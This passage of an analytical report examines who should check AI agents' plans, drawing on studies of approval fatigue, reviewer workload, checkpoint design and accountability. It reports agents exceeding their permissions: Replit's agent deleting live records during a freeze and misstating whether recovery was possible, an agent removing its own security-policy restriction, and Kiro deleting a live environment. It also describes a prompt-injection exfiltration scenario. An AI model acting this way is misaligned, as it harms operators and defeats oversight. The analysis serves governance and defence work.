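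Among real Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of those actions may have been trivial, but a command can delete data, and a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

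In the survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely to approve actions without close review. The survey can't show why, and these developers may use agents more. Still, the finding casts doubt on the idea that companies can solve the problem by warning approvers about the risks.

### How many reviewers a company would need

The number of full-time reviewers is roughly:

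N = A × s × m ÷ T

Here A is the number of actions agents take each day, s is the share sent to a person, m is the minutes per review, and T is the minutes one reviewer can spend reviewing each day.

Suppose an insurer's agents take 20,000 actions a day and each reviewer has six hours, or 360 minutes, for this work. A quick review might take 33 seconds, the median time with the most helpful of the four displays that Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested. A fuller review, in which someone opens the claim file and reads the latest documents, might take six minutes. Rounding up to whole people gives:

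| Share sent for review | Reviews per day | Reviewers needed at 33 seconds each | Reviewers needed at 6 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | 31 | 334 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 4 | 34 |
| 1% | 200 | 1 | 4 |

Each of the 31 people would make about 650 decisions a day, so the check might stop very little even if a large insurer could afford their salaries. They would pass 50 decisions in the first half-hour, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands beyond that point. Reviewing claims isn't the same as approving commands while programming, but the 600th decision probably wouldn't get much attention.

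The calculation also assumes that requests arrive evenly during working hours. If many arrive on Monday morning, or an agent works at night, the company needs more reviewers or has to let actions wait. Waiting increases the risk of stale approvals.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the number of agents was part of the case against relying on people. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) notes that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, and describes human approval as a common measure that isn't always advisable. This is a strong argument against having a person approve everything, but a person could still decide the few cases that matter most, as the better versions of this view propose.

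### Fewer checkpoints

The last row of the table is much more promising. If only 1% of actions need review, four people can spend six minutes on each action, and each person makes about 50 decisions a day instead of 650. The company then has to work out which actions need review.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) place checkpoints with the aim of saving time. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When something looked wrong, the participants typically went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. Checking only at the end can therefore waste a lot of work, while checking every step takes so long that one participant said "I'd rather do it myself". The researchers built a model that compares the time spent checking with the time spent redoing work, and used it to decide when the agent should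 stop for a check.

In a test with 48 people, the chosen checkpoints reduced the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. This is evidence that a few interruptions can be better than none. But the model minimises the time spent correcting and redoing work, and a company can't take back information it has disclosed to a consultancy. If a step is irreversible, the checkpoint has to come before it, even when stopping there takes longer.

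Some users already reserve manual approval for consequential steps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai, who lets the automated check handle all coding work and often runs three or four sessions at once. Kai switches to manual approval for work that touches other teams, such as comments on a colleague's code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

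Anthropic's figures also suggest that people pay more attention to some kinds of request. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Users usually see a plan before the work starts, when it is open to discussion, so many rejections may be about the approach rather than safety. Participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* study trusted most flawed plans, so a company shouldn't assume that people who often reject plans are rejecting the right ones.

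Adding a person behind an automated check may improve safety little if what that person sees doesn't change. In Anthropic's experiment, the software let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those 116. Using both the software and the testers would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person is more likely to help when checkpoints are rare and provide evidence the software couldn't interpret.

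### Showing the effect instead of the command

An approver who sees only "send payment: $4,800" has almost no chance of catching the stale approval. A better request would show the approver that the original approval was based on an estimated loss of $4,800, that the estimate was revised to $7,200 at 11:30, and that a loss of this size needs senior approval. For the finance folder, the approver should see that the file contains figures from the confidential report and that an outside consultancy can open the folder.

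Hossain and colleagues tested how much such information helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what the file contains.

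They assigned 80 volunteers to four displays, 20 people each. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
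| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts. Arranging those facts around the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two displays was small enough to be chance. When a breach depended on a chain of steps, reviewers with either of these displays approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions. These are the composed plans that most need a human check, and one sentence about the combined effect may be too short to explain them.

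The figures would also differ in a company where bad actions are rare. Suppose reviewers see 2,000 actions a day, 20 of them bad. At the rates for the best display, they would stop about 15 of the bad actions but also refuse about 280 legitimate ones. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer of both kinds, because they wouldn't expect half of the actions to be bad. A company therefore has to weigh the legitimate work its reviewers block against the harm they prevent.

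The source of the description matters too. In a case study in Singapore's framework, Tencent's programming agent accompanies a complex command with a plain-language explanation, for example that it will back up a database and leave the original unchanged. The explanation is much easier to understand than the command, but an explanation written by the agent can repeat the agent's mistake, just as the summary of "one material issue" misled the junior underwriter. Hossain and colleagues would take the facts from a separate record of what the agent did and let the reviewer open the evidence for each statement.

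Tencent also limits how often its agent asks for approval. The agent can read files without approval, and permission to edit files lasts for one session. Permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command, although the software can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. Permanent permission reduces fatigue but can easily become outdated, since a command that was harmless in a prototype may be dangerous once the project handles customers' data.

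Hossain and colleagues suggest a way to choose which actions to show people. Their software traces where the contents of each file came from and gives one of three results: the action is allowed, it breaks the user's instructions, or the record is too incomplete to tell. In their tests, the software blocked the action in the last two cases. For the two agents tested, this cut the number of forbidden actions carried out in 120 attempts from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7. But when part of the record was missing, the agents completed only 76.7% of their legitimate tasks.

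They propose sending the incomplete cases to a person and stating clearly what information is missing. In the finance-folder case, the software might have a record that the summary came from a confidential report, but no record of who can open the folder. The analyst could find out by checking the folder's member list.

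## The view that naming one owner can misplace the blame

Suppose a revised estimate at 11:30 puts the loss at $7,200, but the $4,800 claim payment still goes out at 14:00. An investigator looking for the person responsible will quickly find the claims manager's name in the company's register of agents. The investigator may take much longer to establish that the new estimate never reached the manager and that only an engineer could have held the payment.

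Critics of naming a single owner argue that the named person may have to answer for a plan they did not design, could not inspect and had no power to stop. The objection applies to a security chief, an engineer or an approver as much as to a claims manager.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who had limited control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the problem after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

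One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus's computers normally overrode any pilot input that would take the plane outside safe flying conditions. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot stopped working and the plane switched to a mode without these protections. A junior pilot, probably in a panic, pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it.

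The aircraft's design made this mistake harder to correct. Two pilots moved their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. Once the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall (a loss of lift). Whenever a pilot started to lower the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, which made the correction seem like a mistake. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

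French investigators described several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

Elish attributes part of the problem to the rules. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, even though software controls most of the flight. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be found to have failed.

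The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that something was wrong. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are more likely to form soon after a well-publicised accident, and when the system worked as its designers intended.

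A bad composed plan often resembles Flight 447 more than the Therac-25. Each tool may work as designed, and a named person could have intervened, at least in theory. But Elish studied a few famous accidents and how Americans perceived them, not court judgments or discipline at work. The cases show how the wrong person can get blamed, but not how often that happens.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

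Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, provide evidence from ordinary workplaces. They interviewed 16 US workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, for about an hour and a half each. All had used their AI system regularly for at least three months. The researchers found that AI played a different role in each group:

| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker has to do | Example |
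|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Make the decision and answer for it | A radiologist whose software flags possible problems in scans |
| Arbiter | The AI | Explain the decision to customers | A banker whose software approves or refuses loans |
| Manager | The AI, by setting the default | Follow the default or justify departing from it | A café worker whose software assigns shifts and stations |

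The mismatch was clearest when AI was the arbiter. One banker said that customers whose applications fail ask the banker why, because "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." A loan officer could only apologise when one of two customers in very similar situations got a loan and the other didn't. Two branch managers thought the software had judged bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters too harshly, but they could do little to add this context or change the result.

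Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers still answer for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide has moved to AI. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) connects their study with Elish's argument and cites a field study in *Harvard Business Review* covering banking, recruitment and biotechnology. In that field study, workers who had to explain AI's decisions tended to come under pressure to accept them if they couldn't keep learning from the people they explained them to.

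The interviews are limited as evidence about agents. The systems were decision-support tools, and some may have followed fixed rules. Each role also occurred mainly in one industry, so Lee and colleagues can't separate the effect of the role from that of the industry. They interviewed no executives, designers or customers.

Still, the roles help explain what could happen to someone who checks plans. An underwriter who approves policies is supposed to work like the radiologist, with AI as an assistant. But a recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." If the underwriter has to justify every refusal but doesn't have to justify approvals, the agent has in practice become the manager, even though the underwriter's name is on the policy.

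### How responsibility thins out across a plan

A loan refusal is a single decision, whereas many people may contribute to a composed plan. A conceptual paper in the journal *Digital Society* describes a "responsibility cascade", which SmarterArticles summarises as the gradual loss of moral responsibility over the steps of an agent's work.

The finance-folder case could work this way. The analyst asked for a summary that the project team could find. An administrator had given the consultancy access to the folder for good reasons. The operating team let the agent save files there, and the model's developer trained it to complete tasks like this one. Nobody intended to disclose confidential figures. Giessler (2026), summarising the philosopher Luciano Floridi, calls this kind of result "responsibility evaporation", in which everyone involved is responsible, but too little for it to have any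 effect.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, give three reasons why fault is hard to assign. No single person controls the whole chain of causes, agents act faster than people can intervene, and laws written for a sequence of human decisions don't fit well. But they reject the explanation that the agent simply acted autonomously, because people chose its permissions, trained it and authorised its use. In the finance-folder case, an investigator could therefore ask who should have recorded who could open the folder, and why nobody did.

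The same failure can lead to both a responsibility cascade, which spreads responsibility too thinly, and a moral crumple zone, which concentrates blame. The case against each contributor may be weak, but the organisation still wants someone to blame, so it picks the person nearest to the action or the one whose name is on the form. It is hard to predict who that will be. In *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026), the candidates include the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board, and findings differ across studies on which of them people blame.

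### What the expert panel agreed on

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who responded agreed, including 17% who agreed strongly. Another 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral.

Many in the majority thought calling agents autonomous lets companies avoid responsibility. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called it "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore distinguished engineering autonomy from moral or legal autonomy. Among the dissenters, Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University argued that treating agents as autonomous doesn't necessarily make governance fail. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo objected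 to treating them as autonomous in high-stakes decisions, but thought it might be fine elsewhere.

The vote shows that most of these experts want people to remain responsible, but it doesn't settle whether a company should name one owner. A panellist could agree with the statement and want a single owner, a committee or legal liability for the developer. The article accompanying the results recommends both naming a human accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers, the company that uses the agent and the people who defined its task.

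SmarterArticles describes a tension between these recommendations, because naming someone is much easier than building a well-governed system. A company could follow both by making named people responsible for particular decisions, instead of one person for everything an agent does. For claim payments, one person might decide which new facts should stop a payment, another might keep the feed of estimates working, and a third might have the power to hold a payment at 14:00. If the feed failed, the investigator would have a reason to start with the second person.

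### The security chiefs' complaint

Chief information security officers have made a similar complaint about their own role. In October 2026, TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* warned that if nobody clearly owns the risks from AI, companies could blame security chiefs for incidents they can't prevent. Experts told TechTarget that the chiefs' authority must match their accountability.

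A month later, *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (Erwin, 2026) supported this with a survey by Fastly, the internet infrastructure company where Erwin is security chief. In 73% of organisations, the security chief is ultimately accountable for a breach. But IT operations staff help manage incidents in 69% of organisations and cybersecurity teams in 64%, and engineers may handle some attacks. Only 43% say it is clear who owns the response, and another 43% say it isn't.

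Erwin would still hold security chiefs responsible for their own decisions, but proposes that boards ask whether the organisation gave the security chief the means to deal with a known risk and, if it delayed, who accepted that risk. Suppose a security chief warns that an old administrative account lets the claims agent bypass the control layer. The head of claims refuses to pause payments while engineers close the account, and the agent later uses it to make a bad payment. The security chief's title would be a poor reason to blame them, since the head of claims knowingly accepted the risk.

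Security chiefs stand to benefit from this argument, and Fastly sells security products. The survey is also about breaches, which many bad plans don't involve. But the principle doesn't depend on the survey. According to SmarterArticles, a group at Harvard has proposed a similar principle for the law. The proposal would sort agents roughly as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever really controls them.

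### The case for naming someone anyway

Supporters of a named owner reply that without one, nobody acts. If the clerk who receives the police report about the staged loss doesn't know who can hold the payment, the clerk might forward the report to three departments, each of which could reasonably assume that another will deal with it. According to an article on the South African technology site Stuff, unclear authority commonly makes oversight informal and inconsistent, and people step in only after a customer complains or a price looks wrong.

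The panel article makes another practical argument, that regulators, courts and boards need to hold someone responsible and won't accept the agent as an answer. In TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, AI leaders at a conference for chief information officers also call for clear ownership of agents' decisions.

Fastly's figures are consistent with this reply but don't prove it. Half of the organisations Fastly classes as "AI-first" lack clear accountability structures, compared with 23% of the others. The AI-first organisations also take 6.8 months to recover from incidents, compared with 3.9 months for the others. But they probably use AI in more systems, which could slow recovery even if everyone knew who was in charge. And 62% of respondents say shared responsibility speeds up their response, so responsibility need not fall to one owner to be clear.

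MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* starts from the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in 2018 and urges leaders to build shared narratives instead of assigning blame. An honest shared account of a failed plan would help a company learn from it, but someone would still need the power to stop the next bad plan.

The reply is a stronger argument for telling people beforehand who may act than for deciding whom to punish afterwards. A company such as One New Zealand can name a business owner for each agent so that problems reach someone who cares about the outcome, without assuming that the owner is at fault for all of them.

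### Reasonable steps under the Senior Managers Regime

The UK's Senior Managers Regime shows how the law can name a person without blaming them for everything that goes wrong. Each senior manager at a bank, insurer or other regulated financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in the manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager, but it has to prove that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach.

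Regulators have already applied a similar test to technology that a manager didn't build. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined the former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. It found that the officer had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier. A chief information officer can insist on better evidence that a supplier's software is ready, even without being able to inspect every line of it.

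For a claims agent, reasonable steps might include making the software look up the latest estimate, giving someone the power to hold payments, and acting on earlier near misses. A manager who did all this could have a good defence if an unforeseeable bad payment still went out, but one who ignored the operating team's warnings would not. The test fits a business owner's position fairly well, because most of the owner's work happens before the plan runs.

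The Mills Review pointed out that it is harder to say what is reasonable when managers understand little of what an agent does. If an update changes how an agent reads claims files, should the manager have tested the agent again or relied on the supplier's assurance? The answer probably depends on how much harm the agent could do and whether the supplier disclosed the change.

The regime also doesn't stop the insurer from dismissing the clerk who approved the payment, even if a senior manager is found to have taken reasonable steps. And it applies only to financial firms, so a hospital or a retailer would have to adopt such a standard for itself.

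### What would make the blame fair

Whoever must check a plan needs five things before it is fair to blame them for a bad one. If the organisation withheld any of these, whoever made that choice should answer for the consequences.

- Sight of the plan. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what someone asks an agent to do and what it does. Auditing the agent afterwards can reveal the gap, but only monitoring or steering it during the work gives someone a chance to close it. A claims manager who receives a monthly report can fairly answer for ignoring a pattern in the report, but not for missing one payment at 14:00.

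- Time. The software has to hold the step until the person has read the evidence. The holder also needs a manageable number of cases, since someone with 650 decisions to make in a day can't investigate many of them. If the company chose that workload to save money, it should share the blame for what gets through.

- Competence. London Business School's *Who's in charge?* lists understanding, along with time and authority, among the things people need to stop an AI system. It also takes practice. Two of the pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, and Elish cites research showing that skills decline when automation takes over. An insurer could have its reviewers decide some claims from start to finish without the agent, so that they still know what an odd one looks like.

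- Power to stop. The holder must be able to stop the particular step without asking someone who may be asleep or shutting down every other payment. They also need a way to record facts that the software has missed, which the bankers lacked when customers had gone bankrupt because of medical bills.

- Protection when they use that power. Some of the payments a careful clerk holds will turn out to be sound, and customers will complain about the delay. The organisation should judge the clerk by what was known when the payment was due, including when the hold turns out to be unnecessary. If a needless hold counts against the clerk but nobody ever asks about an approval, the clerk will have a good reason to let the next doubtful payment through.

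## What recorded failures show about who could have stopped them

The competing views about who should check an agent's plan disagree on three points:

- whether someone can write down in advance what makes a plan sound;
- whether a person can check a plan before it takes effect;
- whether the person who answers for the result must also have the power to stop the agent.

Supporters of a control layer are the most hopeful that people can write the rules it needs. Supporters of human approval think people can't make some judgements until a particular case comes up, but can make them in time if there are few checkpoints. Companies that name an accountable business owner often give someone else the power to stop the agent, which critics consider unfair to the owner. Three failures from 2025 and 2026 provide a rough test of these claims.

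### Replit's deletion of live records

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from the development platform Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during the freeze. SFist (2025) adds that the agent had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

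Everything needed to refuse the deletion was known beforehand, since the freeze was already in force and the agent had its instructions. A rule against changing live data during a freeze is easy to write, and software could apply it without knowing anything about Lemkin's business. But the freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction to the agent, and nothing else enforced it. The agent could still reach the live database even though it was doing development work.

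Lemkin was both the business owner and the human approver. Because the agent never asked for approval, he could have intervened only if he noticed the deletion as it happened, and by the agent's own account, it destroyed months of work in seconds. Replit's engineers were in a much better position to prevent this, since they could have blocked the agent's access to live data before Lemkin started.

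Okta, which sells identity software, treats the deletion as a failure of authorisation. It blames consent fatigue (its name for approval fatigue), but that doesn't fit the reported events, because the agent went ahead without showing Lemkin the change. Okta recommends short-lived credentials and approvals that the agent has to wait for. An enforced approval might well have prevented the deletion.

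The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he restored it anyway. The agent also said it had "panicked", which several news reports repeated, but it was wrong about the recovery, so it isn't a reliable source on why it deleted the records. Lemkin later told Fortune that knowing more about AI wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but would have given him a reason to challenge what the agent said afterwards.

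Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases is probably the most important change, because it protects live data even if nobody reads the agent's plan.

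### A security policy changed by an agent

George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described another failure in a talk at the RSAC security conference on 24 March 2026 (RSAC, 2026). According to VentureBeat's (2026) report of the talk, an agent at a very large company lacked the permissions to fix a problem, so it removed the restriction from the company's security policy. No attacker had taken control of the agent. Every identity check passed, and the company discovered the change by accident.

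Kurtz didn't name the company, so outsiders can't confirm the story with it. CrowdStrike also sells software that monitors what agents do on a company's machines, and the story gives companies a good reason to buy it. The story is therefore weaker evidence than the Replit deletion, which both the customer and the supplier described in public.

If the story is accurate, the agent was not allowed to make the repair but was allowed to edit the policy that prevented it. Whoever gave it that permission probably didn't realise how much authority it carried. Waxell's *AI Agent Governance* (2026), published by a company that sells software for controlling agents, concedes that removing the permission would most likely have stopped the change. Identity staff could have done that, so the incident is weaker evidence of the limits of identity checks than the phrase "every check passed" suggests.

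Waxell argues more broadly that the agent may have had permission to read the policy, to find the rule that blocked the repair and to edit that rule, but that the three steps together removed a control. A person asked to approve only the edit might have taken it for routine maintenance. If the request had also shown that the policy had just blocked the same agent, the approver would have had an obvious reason to refuse.

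The right approver in this case would have been someone on the security team. That team is responsible for security policy, so its staff have the knowledge, business standing and power to stop the change. Of all the incidents, this one most strongly supports having security staff check plans, but it doesn't show that they could judge an insurance payment equally well.

CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, Elia Zaitsev, concludes instead that security software should track what agents do, because nobody can reliably determine what they intend. The edit was discovered by accident, and tracking would have revealed it sooner. But to prevent the edit, the software would have had to hold it until someone decided whether to allow it. VentureBeat found that none of the vendors it compared at the conference sold a product that specifically detected agents rewriting their own policies. It advised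 companies to list every agent that could do this.

VentureBeat's reports don't mention who was accountable for the change or what the company did next. Kurtz also described 100 agents at another large company that passed a software fix among themselves in the messaging service Slack, until one of them made the change without anyone's approval and the team found out afterwards. Presumably someone on that team had the authority to refuse the fix, but nothing made the agents wait for that person's decision.

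### Kiro and the AWS disruption

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that service was interrupted for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of them as saying that the engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

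Amazon responded publicly that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. A role had the wrong permissions, and Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. Amazon says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about the disruption. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS.

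The two accounts of the December disruption are compatible on the main point, since the agent may have chosen a destructive plan and the role may have been broad enough to allow it. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but an engineer might have hesitated before deleting something customers were using, and the agent apparently didn't. Either narrower permissions or a better check on the plan could have prevented the disruption.

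The plan also shows why a checker has to look at more than the intended result. If an agent deletes an environment and recreates it correctly, everything ends up as it was, but customers lose the service in between. A reviewer who compared only the start and the finish might miss that outage.

Engineers had a way to intervene. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports Amazon's statement that the staff member involved had broader permissions than expected. If an engineer authorised Kiro to resolve the issue in general, that approval may not have covered deleting the environment. Whoever configured the role could also have prevented the deletion by restricting the role's permissions in advance.

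By attributing the failure to "user error", Amazon blamed a human, though it named nobody. Whether that is fair to the engineer depends on who set up the role and whether the engineer knew how much it allowed. Amazon says it has since added many safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. This could mean that a colleague approves an engineer's access or reviews each change. A colleague who only approved the access wouldn't necessarily see an agent's plan to delete something.

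### The three incidents compared

| | Replit, July 2025 | Unnamed large company, reported March 2026 | AWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Agent deletes live records during a freeze; customer restores them | Agent meets a restriction and removes it from the security policy | Agent deletes and recreates a live environment, according to the press |
| What the agent could do | Reach the live database, though its instructions forbade changes | Edit the policy that restricted it | Use a role with broader permissions than expected |
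| Known at execution time | The freeze and the duty to show changes first | The restriction that had blocked the agent | Probably that customers were using the system |
| Who could have stopped it | Replit's engineers; the customer only by catching it in the act | Security staff, by removing or holding the edit | The engineers using Kiro, or whoever configured the role |
| Who answered for it | Replit's chief executive, in public | Not reported | Amazon blamed user error and named nobody |
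| What changed | Separate databases, better recovery, a planning-only mode | Not reported | Peer review for production access and other safeguards |
| Could a rule have caught it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did a person check the plan? | No, the agent didn't ask | None reported | Engineers reportedly let the agent work alone |
| Did the power to stop match the blame? | Yes for Replit, though the customer bore the immediate loss | Unknown | Unclear, because the engineer may not have set the permissions |

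The incidents suggest that people can write the rules in advance, which favours having the operating team and its control layer check the plan. Software could enforce short rules such as "change nothing live during a freeze", "no agent edits its own restrictions" and "no agent deletes a live environment without a second approval".

This support is weaker than it looks, partly because the missing rule is easy to write once an incident has shown what it should be. The engineers and security staff were also protecting systems they already understood, whereas a rule about insurance claims has to come from the claims department. Failures in software systems are therefore likely to make the operating team look better suited to the check than failures in other departments would.

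The incidents are weaker evidence on whether a person can check a plan in time, because nobody is known to have reviewed one of these plans and approved it by mistake. People either took no part in the decision or had withdrawn from it. In the Replit case, a person would have had serious trouble checking in time unless software had paused the deletion. Speed matters less in the Kiro case, where an engineer could presumably have asked for the plan before letting the agent start.

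An incident on Amazon's retail website is more informative about human checking. Fortune (2026) reported four serious incidents there in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour outage that stopped shoppers from checking out. Amazon told Fortune that only one of the incidents it reviewed was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. In the AI-related incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents described a broader "trend of incidents" tied to changes made with AI's help, so Amazon's public account and its documents may conflict on how common the problem was.

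In that incident, the error reached the live system even though a person stood between it and the agent. The engineer needed to know that the wiki page was out of date, just as a claims approver needs to know when an estimate is out of date. Another engineer reading the same page could have made the same mistake. Amazon also denied that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

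The Replit deletion is the clearest case for judging whether accountability has to come with the power to stop the agent. Replit could have prevented the deletion, and it accepted responsibility and changed its product. If Lemkin had been the named business owner at a large firm, he could have been blamed for a loss he had almost no means of preventing.

Blame was more contested at PocketOS, whose founder, Jer Crane, described on X in April 2026 how an agent deleted three months of customer data in nine seconds. Crane blamed the programming tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane instead. Crane had chosen to use the agent and its suppliers had built it, so each side could point to something the other controlled. Agreeing beforehand on who was supposed to prevent a deletion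 might have shortened the argument, but the agreement alone wouldn't have prevented one.

### Five governance configurations

An incident shows how one arrangement failed, but not how another would have handled the same work. *Governing Agentic AI in Enterprise Workflows* addresses this by comparing five ways of governing agents. Mutale, Kumar and Sivasubramaniam (2026) presented the study at AMCIS, an academic conference on information systems.

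Each configuration specifies how much the agent may do alone, how people and agents work together, and which machine-learning guardrails the company builds into the workflow. The researchers treat autonomy as a setting that a company should adjust to the risk of the work. On that view, Kiro might reasonably have been allowed to act freely in a test environment but given much less freedom in a live one.

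They judged the configurations on four outcomes: how well the workflow performed, whether it complied with the rules, whether people relied on the agent to an appropriate degree, and how clear it was who was accountable. Measuring these separately makes sense because an arrangement can do well on one and badly on another. For example, requiring a manager to sign off every step would make it clear who was accountable for each decision but slow the work.

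The method is design science research, in which researchers build a solution to a practical problem and then evaluate it. Mutale and colleagues conclude that the fit between the parts of a configuration affects all four outcomes. Their abstract doesn't rank the five or give the size of any difference, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the others. AMCIS (2026) lists the study among its top 25% of papers, which suggests that reviewers thought well of it but doesn't confirm the results.

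Design science shares a weakness with the 42-case replay of the claims controller, because in both the people who build the solution also choose how to evaluate it. The study also compares methods of control rather than departments, so an insurer could adopt any of the five configurations and still have to decide whether the claims manager, an engineer or a security analyst should respond when a guardrail holds a payment.

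### Failures that make the news

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Cyera sells data-security products, so it has a reason to look for such cases, but the number gives some sense of scale. Even if all three incidents in the table are among the 188, they make up less than 2% of the total.

They are also unlikely to be typical. Lemkin and Crane both posted about their losses on social media. Kurtz told the security-policy story to potential customers, and the Kiro disruption interested journalists partly because it happened at Amazon. A deleted database is hard to miss, but a confidential summary might sit in a shared folder for months before anyone realises that a consultancy can read it. An insurer that pays $4,800 on an outdated approval may record the payment as correct. None of the three incidents clearly involves a stale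 approval, which could easily be because companies rarely notice such approvals.

The records can be unreliable too. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data. The AI Incident Database lists several articles about Kiro alongside Amazon's reply, but much of the coverage repeats a single Financial Times report based on four sources and so doesn't independently confirm it.

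The most serious gap in published failures is that they leave out the checks that worked. If a clerk holds a bad payment, the customer waits a day and no journalist hears about it. An incident is included only if every check in place failed, so the incidents can't show how often any kind of check succeeds.

Suppose one company relies on its business owners, whose staff stop 950 of the 1,000 bad plans its agents produce in a year. Another relies on a control layer, and the software stops 50 of the 100 bad plans its agents produce. Each company has 50 failures, so they would look equally careless in the press, although the first stopped 95% of its bad plans and the second only half. Telling them apart would require knowing how many bad plans each company's agents produced, including those that were stopped.

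## How an organisation can test whether anyone holds this duty

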